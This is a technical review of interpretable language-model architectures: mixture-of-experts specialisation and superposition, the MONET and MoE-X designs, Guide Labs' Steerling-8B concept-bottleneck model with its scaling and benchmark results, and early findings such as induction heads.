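Weight-sparse transformers are readable but take an enormous amount of compute. A mixture-of-experts model also leaves most of its weights unused on any one token, but it needs less compute than a dense model of the same quality. Developers adopted the design for that reason, and interpretability researchers later asked whether it also made models easier to understand.

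### How routing works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the transformer's MLP with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The router is a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector x gives each expert a score, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. Its output is

y = Σ g_i·E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and the sum covers only the selected experts. In a common version, the proportions g_i come from applying softmax to the selected scores. If four experts score 3, 2, 2 and 1, their outputs count for 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%.

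One of the models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) has 64 experts in each of its 15 layers and uses 4 of them per token. Each expert is a quarter of the size of an ordinary MLP, so the four together take about as much arithmetic as the MLP they replace. The published totals imply that each expert has about 8.3 million weights:

| Part of the model | Weights stored | Weights used per token |
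|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.0 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Everything else | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Total | 8.5 billion | 1.0 billion |

The mixture-of-experts model does nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token as a dense model with 1.0 billion weights, but it has 8.5 times as many weights to store what it learns.

GPUs handle this kind of sparsity well because the unused weights form whole blocks. Each expert is an ordinary dense MLP, as *MoNDE* (2024) explains, so the chip can group the tokens by expert, process each group, and put the results back in their original order. For example, the models in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) train on 65,536 tokens at a time and send each one to 4 of 32 experts, so each expert receives 8,192 tokens on average. The chip can then use each weight it fetches thousands of times, which it cannot do when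 the nonzero weights are scattered.

This only works if the tokens are spread fairly evenly. Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers either penalise imbalance during training or adjust a small bias added to each expert's score. Mixtures also need a lot of memory, since every expert must be available even if few tokens use it. They also overfit more than dense models when training repeats the same text, which could become a greater disadvantage if new text becomes scarce.

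### How mixtures became standard

Noam Shazeer and colleagues designed the modern version of the mixture-of-experts layer in 2017. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), Shazeer's team wanted to make very large networks more efficient, while other researchers hoped that routing would also help interpretability. Google's Switch Transformer (2021) simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert, and reached over a trillion weights.

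Later models use more and smaller experts. These are some of the open-weight models that appear in recent research:

| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |

*Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 experts for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 128 ordinary experts per layer, of which 6 are active, and one shared expert. The model uses 3.3 billion of its 31.7 billion weights per token, or about 10%.

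The design spread because it saves compute. OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights and uses about 1 billion per token, can outperform dense models trained with 6–7 times as much compute. The constraints in the previous two sections mostly increased the compute that models needed, or at best left it about the same.

### Do mixtures have less superposition?

Elhage and colleagues conjectured that superposition would no longer be worthwhile if inactive neurons required no compute. Mixture-of-experts models come much closer to this condition than dense models do.

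*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features and then reconstruct them. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions. The mixtures also had 20 in total, but divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used a fifth to a quarter of the experts on each input. The dense network represented more features than it had dimensions, while the mixtures stayed closer to one feature per dimension, especially those with many experts.

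However, the dense network also reconstructed the features more accurately at every level of feature sparsity. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew, and the mixtures used only about a quarter as many dimensions at a time as the dense network. Even so, the experiment does not support Chaudhari and colleagues' suggestion that mixtures may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". Some experts also failed to acquire a clear role. When Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with ten experts each in another test, 461 of the 1,000 experts did not represent any feature without superposition.

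Herbst, Wermter and Lee looked for the same effect in 12 language models in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, and trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from one neuron or a few. One neuron often worked nearly as well as several in mixtures, but usually did much worse in dense models. OLMoE, a mixture, also did better on this test than a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many weights per token. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, had neurons that were less clear than those of Qwen3, which activates a sixteenth.

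The comparison favours mixtures in two ways. First, the researchers kept the best result from any expert in any layer. For each concept, this gave OLMoE 1,024 chances of a good neuron (64 experts in each of 16 layers), while a dense model had one chance per layer, although each of its MLPs is larger. Second, they tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. Neurons in mixtures are probably somewhat clearer, but by less than these results suggest.

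### What a single expert does

Despite their name, the experts in early studies did not appear to specialize in subjects such as medicine or law. "Mixtral of Experts" reported no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts" by topic. Other early studies found that experts responded mainly to particular tokens or to syntax. In the OpenMoE model, a token went to largely the same experts regardless of context.

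In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that syntax matters more than subject. They gave three mixture-of-experts models exam questions from 57 subjects. In the layers they describe in detail, a group of two to five experts received 30–70% of the router's total weight across nearly all subject areas. These experts handled words such as "the", "in" and "which", as well as question marks. Technical vocabulary was spread across many other experts. Disabling the group in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, though the researchers didn't check whether disabling other experts would have a similar effect. They also measured routing mostly at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, which could make subjects look more alike than they are.

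But context can also affect routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, compared how gpt-oss-20b routes the word "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming. The two uses went to largely the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE ignored context because its developers had not trained it enough. They argue that tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts because the router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix. If so, understanding why a token went to an expert requires understanding the vectors, which is the problem that interpretability researchers already had with dense models.

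Herbst and colleagues are more optimistic. They gave a language model the passages in which an expert changed the residual stream most, and asked it to describe the expert's role in a sentence. A second model then used the description to predict which passages activated the expert. For most experts, the second model's F1 score was above 0.8. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The descriptions were often very narrow. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes the endings of chemical names. A Qwen3 expert responds to Iranian provinces and counties.

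They also wrote new prompts to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. The intended expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. Since OLMoE uses eight experts per token, this mainly shows that the router had selected it. On prompts written for other experts, the router selected it only about 20% of the time. The descriptions therefore predict some of what an expert does but may still leave out most of it.

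Half of the test passages used by Herbst and colleagues activated the expert, so a model that always guessed "active" would have scored 0.67. Those passages also activated the expert strongly. Lasy and colleagues used a more typical sample, in which 15% of passages activated the expert and always guessing "active" scores 0.26. On this test, the same method of describing experts scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. Listing the 100 tokens that most often went to each expert did about as badly, scoring 0.30 and 0.34.

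They then used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. After sorting the features into about 50 groups by meaning, they found an average expert's 20 features came from 11 groups. Features from an expert with a single subject would all come from one group, while 20 features chosen at random would come from about 17. One expert responded to both instructions for compiling C++ programs and herbs and spices. Another combined medical conditions with electronic components. Descriptions built from 45 such features per expert raised the scores to 0.49 and 0.60, a clear improvement that still leaves much of the routing unexplained.

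Superposition theory could explain these odd combinations. Features interfere only when they are active together, so a router can reduce interference by giving the same expert subjects that rarely appear in the same passage, such as C++ and cookery. Load balancing may add to the effect, because it spreads a batch of text on one subject over many experts.

This would also reconcile the results. If an expert uses some neurons for C++ and others for spices, each neuron could be easy to interpret even though the expert as a whole isn't. People would then learn little about what a model was doing from which experts were active, and would still have to study the neurons inside them. Lasy and colleagues suggest interpreting combinations of experts instead, but OLMoE has about 4.4 billion possible combinations in each layer.

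### MONET

If experts have several roles because there are too few of them, adding more should make them more specialized. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found this in image classification. One expert in a model with 32 handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, while many experts in a model with 1,024 responded to only one kind of image.

Separate experts take up a lot of memory. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that a million single-neuron experts would add 103 billion weights to a model that uses 1.3 billion per token. MONET avoids this by assembling its experts from shared parts. In one version, each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second half. This gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts, while the number of weights grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

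Park and colleagues trained MONET models with up to 4.1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, alongside dense models in the style of LLaMA. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks for the better version of MONET:

| Weights (MONET / dense) | No examples in the prompt: MONET / dense | Five examples: MONET / dense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85B / 0.77B | 45.3 / 46.3 | 48.5 / 49.2 |
| 1.4B / 1.3B | 47.8 / 48.4 | 51.0 / 51.8 |
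| 4.1B / 3.8B | 51.1 / 52.0 | 55.0 / 56.7 |

MONET was slightly worse in every comparison despite having more weights. It also loses the main advantage of a mixture, because sending tokens to separate blocks is impractical with so many experts. Instead, the layer computes all the expert halves for every token and multiplies most of the results by zero. After training on the same number of tokens, OLMoE, an ordinary mixture, scored 50.2 without examples in the prompt while using about 1 billion weights per token, compared with 47.8 for the 1.4-billion-weight MONET. The two models trained on different data, so the comparison is rough.

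Park and colleagues report that they could remove a subject or a language from MONET by switching off the relevant experts, with little effect on other abilities. But individual experts weren't always as specific as the name "mixture of monosemantic experts" implies. An expert they label "chemical compounds" responds to the letters in SO₂ and HClO, but also to the F in "Formula F2", which in context is a product or recipe name.

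### MoE-X and sparse activations

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the number of experts small and tried to make the neurons inside them easier to interpret. Their model, MoE-X, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Each expert uses ReLU, so that most neurons output exactly zero, and the router favours experts that it estimates will have the fewest active neurons.

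They tested it first on records of chess games, because the position on the board gives a known answer to what a neuron might represent. "Coverage" is how well the best single neuron detects each fact about the board, and "reconstruction" is how well the neurons together recover the position. All the models used the same number of weights per move:

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
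| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, GEGLU | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| MONET (better version) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture was already easier to interpret than the dense models, and MoE-X was easier still, without a higher loss. MONET did worse than the dense GeLU model despite having hundreds of thousands of experts. Yang and colleagues suspect that MONET's routing method is the cause, because it makes the experts' scores depend on one another, which keeps the experts from working independently. GEGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, had the lowest loss and the lowest coverage, which fits the earlier finding that developers chose their MLPs for performance alone.

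Most of MoE-X's gain came from ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 and raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829 even with an ordinary router. Yet the dense ReLU model's neurons were less clear than those of the dense GeLU model. In separate tests, making activations sparser usually improved coverage, particularly in larger models, but the sparsest setting was not always the best. Together with Korznikov and colleagues' results, this suggests that sparse activations make neurons clearer if the layer is also wide enough for many concepts to have their own neuron.

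MoE-X performed about as well on ordinary text as a standard mixture-of-experts model. Its perplexity on web pages (lower is better) was 19.4 at the smaller size, compared with 18.4 for the standard model, and 14.8 at the larger size, compared with 15.4. In automated tests, descriptions of the smaller MoE-X's neurons were about as accurate as descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, and descriptions of the larger MoE-X's neurons were more accurate.

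Sparse activations can also save compute, because a neuron that outputs zero has no effect on the rest of the model. In a gated MLP with three matrices of equal size, the layer can compute the gate first and skip the parts of the other two matrices that belong to inactive neurons. If a tenth of the neurons are active, the layer does 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 matrices' worth of arithmetic instead of 3, a saving of 60%. The saving can't exceed two thirds, because the layer must always compute the full gate. It is also harder to achieve when a chip processes many tokens together, because different tokens activate different neurons.

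*Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) activates only some of the neurons inside each expert. This lets the model run more experts with the same number of weights per token. Four ordinary experts, with three matrices each, use 12 matrices' worth of weights per token. Ten experts with a tenth of their neurons active use 1.2 matrices' worth each, which also totals 12. Developers could adopt such a design for efficiency alone, and it might also make neurons easier to interpret.

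### Why the interpretable versions haven't spread

No large developer appears to have adopted MONET or MoE-X. Lasy and colleagues point out that designs that rely on very many experts need more than is efficient for a given amount of compute. This objection doesn't apply to MoE-X, which has only eight. But its largest version combined eight experts of the size found in a 354-million-weight GPT-2, so developers have little evidence of how it would perform in a model hundreds of times larger.

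*Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes ongoing work that builds on MONET with models of under a billion weights, each trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs. Groups of experts in these models have come to specialise in areas such as code and biomedical text, but the work has not yet shown that single experts represent single concepts.

A commenter on the post raised a problem that could affect any such design. Suppose that one expert alone means "dog" and another alone means "cat", but both together mean "bird". Each expert would look simple, but their combination would encode a third concept. Training to lower the loss encourages this, so limiting how many experts can be active may only move superposition from neurons to combinations of experts. The author plans to check for this by testing whether pairs of experts are active together in ways that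 their separate activity doesn't predict.

Interpretable mixtures are also harder to justify because ordinary ones already save compute. MoE-X would have to offer developers another advantage, and its best chance may be its ReLU experts, which could further reduce the compute needed to run a model. However, developers who adopted MoE-X for that reason could drop its sparsity-aware router, or replace ReLU as soon as they found something faster.

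## Concept layers and the Steerling-8B language model

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. Her argument was mainly about structured data, such as a table of patients' ages and test results, where every column already means something to a person. Text is harder because a single token means little by itself, so the model has to construct more useful concepts.

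Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They call the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and report that their interpretable language models match equivalent opaque ones. The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from the company Guide Labs. Its last step breaks each prediction into contributions from a list of concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, say that this adds a small overhead that doesn't grow as models get larger.

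### Concept bottlenecks

Steerling adapts the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model with this design first estimates how strongly each named concept applies to the input, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. A bird classifier might estimate wing colour and beak shape and use them to choose a species. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct the estimate and see how the prediction changes.

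The drawback is that the prediction can't use anything the concepts leave out. Suppose a language model has a concept for European capitals but none for individual countries. The final step then receives the same input for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If the two are equally common, the best it can do is give Paris and Rome a probability of 50% each. Its loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, on a word that an ordinary model would predict almost perfectly. A longer list of concepts helps, but language contains far more distinctions than anyone could name.

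A model can also learn to bypass the bottleneck through leakage. Each estimate is a number, and small differences in it can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Leakage improves predictions but makes the concept names misleading. Koh and colleagues prevented it by training the two stages separately. Later researchers added a second channel for information that the named concepts miss, and Steerling has one too.

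### Building the concept library

A concept bottleneck needs training data labelled with concepts. Guide Labs found no suitable library for text as varied as a language model's training data, so it built one:

1. An existing language model with 24 billion weights tagged 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. The researchers sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The same language model named the rest.
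3. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, ranging from broad themes to narrow topics. With some extra labels for things like tone, the total came to 33,732.
4. They trained a much smaller model to recognise these concepts, and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The library's concept names seem reasonable. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw the words most characteristic of each concept and rated how well various names fitted them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. But when people first saw such word lists without a name, they rated the words as forming a recognisable concept only 55% of the time.

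The labels on the training text are less accurate than the names. An AI judge rated how relevant each label was to its passage, with 3 out of 5 meaning "moderately present". Labels from the small model averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived from the original tags.

The library's coverage is also uneven. About 38% of the concepts are scientific, and nearly all of them describe what a passage is about. There are around 80 labels for tone and only eight for categories relevant to AI alignment. Detecting deception requires knowing what a model is trying to do, and a list of topics may not help much with that.

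### How the layer splits a prediction

Steerling is a diffusion language model. Instead of predicting one token after another, it starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. As in an ordinary transformer, a matrix turns the final vector h at each position into a score for every possible token, called a logit. The concept layer comes just before this matrix and writes h as a sum of three parts:

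h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by how active its concept is. The second, u, is the same kind of sum for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is what remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts are active at each position.

Since the final matrix is linear, each part makes a separate contribution to a token's logit. Here is a made-up example with vectors of only two numbers. The text is a recipe, h is (2.6, 0.4), and the model is choosing between "oven", whose row in the matrix is (2, −1), and "court", whose row is (−1, 2):

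| Part of h | Vector | Contribution to "oven" | Contribution to "court" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Baking", 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 | −1.8 |
| "Law", 0.1 × (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Unknown concepts | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Total | (2.6, 0.4) | 4.8 | −1.8 |

If these were the only two tokens, "oven" would have a probability of 99.9%. Without the contributions from "baking", the logits would be 1.2 and 0, and the probability would fall to 77%. So "baking" explains most of the model's preference for "oven".

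Several additions to the training objective are meant to make this split informative. One rewards the model for recognising the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model only has to detect a concept somewhere in the passage. If its estimates for a concept on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the probability that the concept occurs at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 78%. A second addition trains the unknown concepts to represent what the labelled ones miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model relies on it less.

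Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts by adding up the absolute contributions. In the "oven" example, the named concepts contribute 3.4, the unknown ones 0.5 and the residual 0.9, so the share from concepts is 3.9/4.8, or 81%. Steerling's average is 88%, but this figure includes the unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from the named ones.

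### What the residual lets through

Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to h. After training, the layer's output therefore equals its input, and the layer doesn't restrict what the model can predict. Any model's final vector can be written as a sum of chosen vectors plus a remainder. Steerling's split is more informative only because training encouraged h to line up with the concepts.

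This makes Steerling much less constrained than the models of Koh and colleagues. One of Barbiero and colleagues' conditions for an interpretable model is that fixing the concepts should fix the output. Steerling doesn't meet this condition, because the residual can change while every concept stays the same.

Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a model with 1.5 billion weights, and its loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the improvement over chance, even though the model still had the unknown concepts. The researchers kept the residual because they didn't know how this gap would change at larger scale.

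A layer that forces everything through concepts makes the model clearly worse, which is evidence for the trade-off between interpretability and capability that the rest of the study disputes. The claim that the loss in capability is small applies only to a layer that lets information bypass the concepts.

The layer also explains only the last step of the computation. Steerling's 32 ordinary transformer layers determine how active each concept is, and they are no easier to follow than those in other models. By contrast, the Prototype Transformer replaced attention in every layer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

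### The scaling study

To measure the cost of the concept layer, the researchers trained ordinary next-token transformers and diffusion models like Steerling, both with and without the layer. At each of four compute budgets, they trained several sizes of model and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve. They then fitted a curve of the form L = a·C^α to these losses. Unlike the formula in the introduction, this one has no separate term for irreducible loss, which they estimated with a second fit:

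| Model | Exponent α (90% interval) | Fall in loss from 10× compute | Irreducible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

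Madsen and colleagues describe the differences as a small, fixed offset rather than one that grows. If the exponents held, the concept models would improve faster than the ordinary ones and eventually overtake them. But the researchers think these slopes are too steep to last.

The concept layer makes up most of the smallest models. When the rest of the model has about 10 million weights, the layer accounts for 89% of the total and, by the researchers' formula for compute, about two thirds of the arithmetic. At 1.5 billion weights, it accounts for 12% of the weights and 9% of the arithmetic, and in Steerling it has only 4% of the weights. Larger concept models therefore improve partly because the layer's share shrinks. That improvement can happen only once. Meanwhile, it could hide a real penalty that grows with scale, and a disadvantage of 0.01 in the exponent could easily go unnoticed.

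The study describes its experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists differ by a factor of only 17 for ordinary models (6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations) and 31 for concept models (10¹⁹ to 3.1×10²⁰). The concept models started at a higher budget because results for the smallest ones were unreliable. If the true curves bend, fitting them over different ranges can produce different slopes even when the models scale equally well.

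The estimates of irreducible loss are another warning sign. Irreducible loss should depend on the text, not on whether a model has a concept layer, yet both estimates are about 0.7 lower with the layer than without it. The intervals are wide enough to allow for no difference, but their width also means that four budgets were too few to determine the shape of the curves.

Steerling was trained with 7.6×10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the study, so it can be used to test how well the curves extrapolate. The predicted loss was 2.25 from the simple curve and 2.61 from the one with an irreducible loss. The actual loss was 2.72, so the steep slope did not last. The second prediction was much closer, but its error of 0.11 is still substantial. With an irreducible loss of 1.94, the reducible loss was 0.78 instead of the predicted 0.67. Making up that difference would take roughly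 three to five times the compute, if the scaling exponent is between 0.093 and 0.154. Steerling's training data and schedule differed from those of the small models, which may explain some of the error.

That test shows how well small concept models predict a large one, but not how much better the large one would have been without concepts. The paired comparisons also leave out any capability lost by using diffusion. That loss would count as part of the loss from building for interpretability, because Guide Labs chose diffusion partly for that purpose. A model trained on masked text has a natural way to represent a missing word, which helps when measuring how much each input word matters.

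A small penalty is still plausible, since the finished layer passes h through unchanged and adds little arithmetic to a large model. But this study can't show whether the penalty is fixed or grows slowly.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models were more interpretable on all four of their measures. The improvement is real in that the concept layer did more of what they trained it to do. Predictions depended less on the residual, and the named and unknown concepts overlapped less. An AI judge found a closer match between a concept's name and the tokens the concept makes more likely. Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5 on this last measure, slightly below the 3.87 predicted from the small models.

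The measure of whether the model detects the right concepts is less informative. Steerling's error is 0.002 averaged over all 33,732 labels, but a typical passage has only about eight of them. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the rounded figure about how well Steerling recognises concepts.

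None of these measures applies to a model without a concept layer, so the study can't show whether Steerling is easier to understand than an ordinary model analysed with post hoc methods.

### Training the full-size model

Guide Labs first trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, which took about 161,000 GPU-hours. Some abilities got worse in the second half of this training. The model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The main cause was a schedule that gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%, which left the model with too little context. In a small trial, this schedule had looked slightly better than the alternative.

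A further 150 billion tokens of "mid-training" corrected much of this. The researchers returned to a balanced range of masking and added more mathematics and code. MMLU rose by 17 percentage points to 46%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 14% to 44%. In a shorter comparison of the two masking schedules, the balanced one raised MMLU to 42% while the heavy one left it at 28%, so the concept layer did not cause these problems.

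Mid-training also made the model rely more on its own concepts. Pretraining had often replaced the model's concept estimates with the correct labels, and still did so half the time by the end. In a small trial, removing these labels earlier in training had produced concepts that matched their names much less well (2.6 out of 5, against 3.7). Mid-training phased the labels out completely, since they aren't available when the model is in use. It also dropped the residual more often, and the share of predictions attributed to concepts rose from 85% to 88%.

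### Comparison with other models

The headline result is that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Its average on seven tests is 51.6, and the mean for the six other models is 57.8. Separating the two maths tests from the rest gives a less flattering picture:

| Model | Average of five non-maths tests | GSM8K | Harder maths | Average of all seven |
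|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 61.8 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 64.0 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 64.3 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 70.4 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 66.1 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 71.1 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.9 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 67.3 |

Steerling's average is higher than LLaMA 2's and DeepSeek's only because of maths, where mid-training had given it a large boost. On the other five tests, which cover common sense, general knowledge and science, its average is lower than every other model's. The scores for the other models come from separate reports, so their test conditions may differ. OLMo 2's unusually high score on one science test (79.8%, when no other model exceeded 54%) suggests that they do.

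The comparison provides little evidence about whether the concept layer reduces performance. Steerling used less compute, which counts in its favour. But it also used newer, better-filtered data than the older models, which can improve performance with any architecture. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, also used different data and more compute.

Comparison with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same schedule, would separate these effects. Madsen and colleagues report no such model, so the most important number, the difference in performance between the two architectures, is unknown. The omission is understandable, because training a second model would have roughly doubled the cost of the project.

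The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. On a different set of six tests, Steerling averaged 33.6 and five other tuned models averaged 45.4. DeepSeek was behind Steerling before tuning but ahead of it afterward. Guide Labs used only one round of supervised training on example conversations, so less tuning may explain part of the gap. The tuning also made the named and unknown concepts overlap more than at any earlier reported stage, which makes the explanations less clear.

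### Steering the model

A concept layer might be worth some loss of capability if it gave people better control. To steer Steerling towards a concept, the software adds that concept's vector to the model's activations while it generates text. The researchers tested this on 72 concepts. An AI judge rated how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well written it was, both from 0 to 2, and a combined score penalised texts that did badly on either:

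| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the pretrained model, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing was so much worse that prompting did better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the intervention. Madsen and colleagues explain that training had not included such interventions. Their explanation fits the layer's position at the very end of the model. The output step uses the concept vectors directly, but nothing in particular would have trained the earlier layers to respond to them.

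Mid-training therefore included four short phases that trained the model to respond to added concept vectors. This improved steering without noticeably lowering scores on other tests. The final steering score only equalled the score from prompting the pretrained model, and the researchers give no prompting score for the mid-trained model. Steering could still be useful where prompts are unreliable, for instance if a user is trying to override them, but this experiment didn't test that.

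### Annotation costs and adoption

Madsen and colleagues don't report the resources used for annotation, but the compute was probably modest. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion weights, and running it once over 1.5 trillion tokens takes around 1.8×10²¹ operations, or 2.4% of the compute used to train Steerling. The initial tagging with the larger model might add another 1–2%, assuming about 500 tokens per passage for the text, instructions and tags. These estimates exclude failed attempts and the staff time to build and check the library.

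Labelling a token takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the model being trained, so labelling would take a smaller share of the training compute for a frontier model. The labour might not shrink in the same way, because a developer who wanted concepts for reasoning or deception would have to define them, find a reliable way to label them, and probably label the training data again.

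Guide Labs uses the design in a commercial product called Clarity, a platform that serves Steerling to users and opened by invitation in June 2026. Other researchers have used concept bottlenecks in models of proteins and single cells, but those models are much smaller and have far fewer concepts.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the first release in February, emphasises that users can trace outputs to concepts and training data, and suppress unwanted concepts without retraining. This case for the model doesn't depend on better predictions. The announcement also suggests that such controls could replace thousands of safety-training examples. If that worked reliably, a developer could save money on alignment even if pretraining cost slightly more. For now, the concept layer mainly appeals to organisations that need to audit a model's outputs and can accept a less capable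 model.

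## Findings about attention and vision that changed later architectures

Interpretability research can also influence architectures without anyone adopting an interpretable design, when a finding about an ordinary model inspires a different architecture. The best-documented example starts with the finding that transformers have a circuit for repeating earlier text. This led, through several other designs, to a 2026 model with 2.8 trillion weights, though how much credit interpretability deserves is debatable.

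### An early example from image classification

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined the convolutional network that had won the ImageNet competition a year earlier. They picked one activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse to get a picture of what had caused that activation.

The pictures pointed to two problems. The filters in the first layer responded to very coarse and very fine patterns but to little in between. The second layer contained artefacts because the first layer's filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus therefore shrank the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The right label was then missing from the network's top five guesses for 16.5% of images, down from 18.1%.

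The visualisations may not account for the whole improvement. The new first layer does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as the old one because it applies smaller filters at four times as many positions, and three later layers also have more connections. Widening the middle layers, which required no visualisation, lowered the error further, to 16.0%.

Zeiler and Fergus noted that entries in the 2013 competition had already beaten their design. Vision transformers later did well with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which amounts to moving a filter 16 pixels at a time, so the small steps that helped this network aren't a general rule.

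### Induction heads

Suppose a transformer has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict "sat":

1. In the earlier layer, a "previous token head" adds information to each token about the one before it. The vector for "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
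2. In the later layer, the induction head at the final "cat" looks for a token that followed an earlier "cat". Its query matches the key at "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which makes it more likely as the next word.

This works for any repeated sequence, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. It needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

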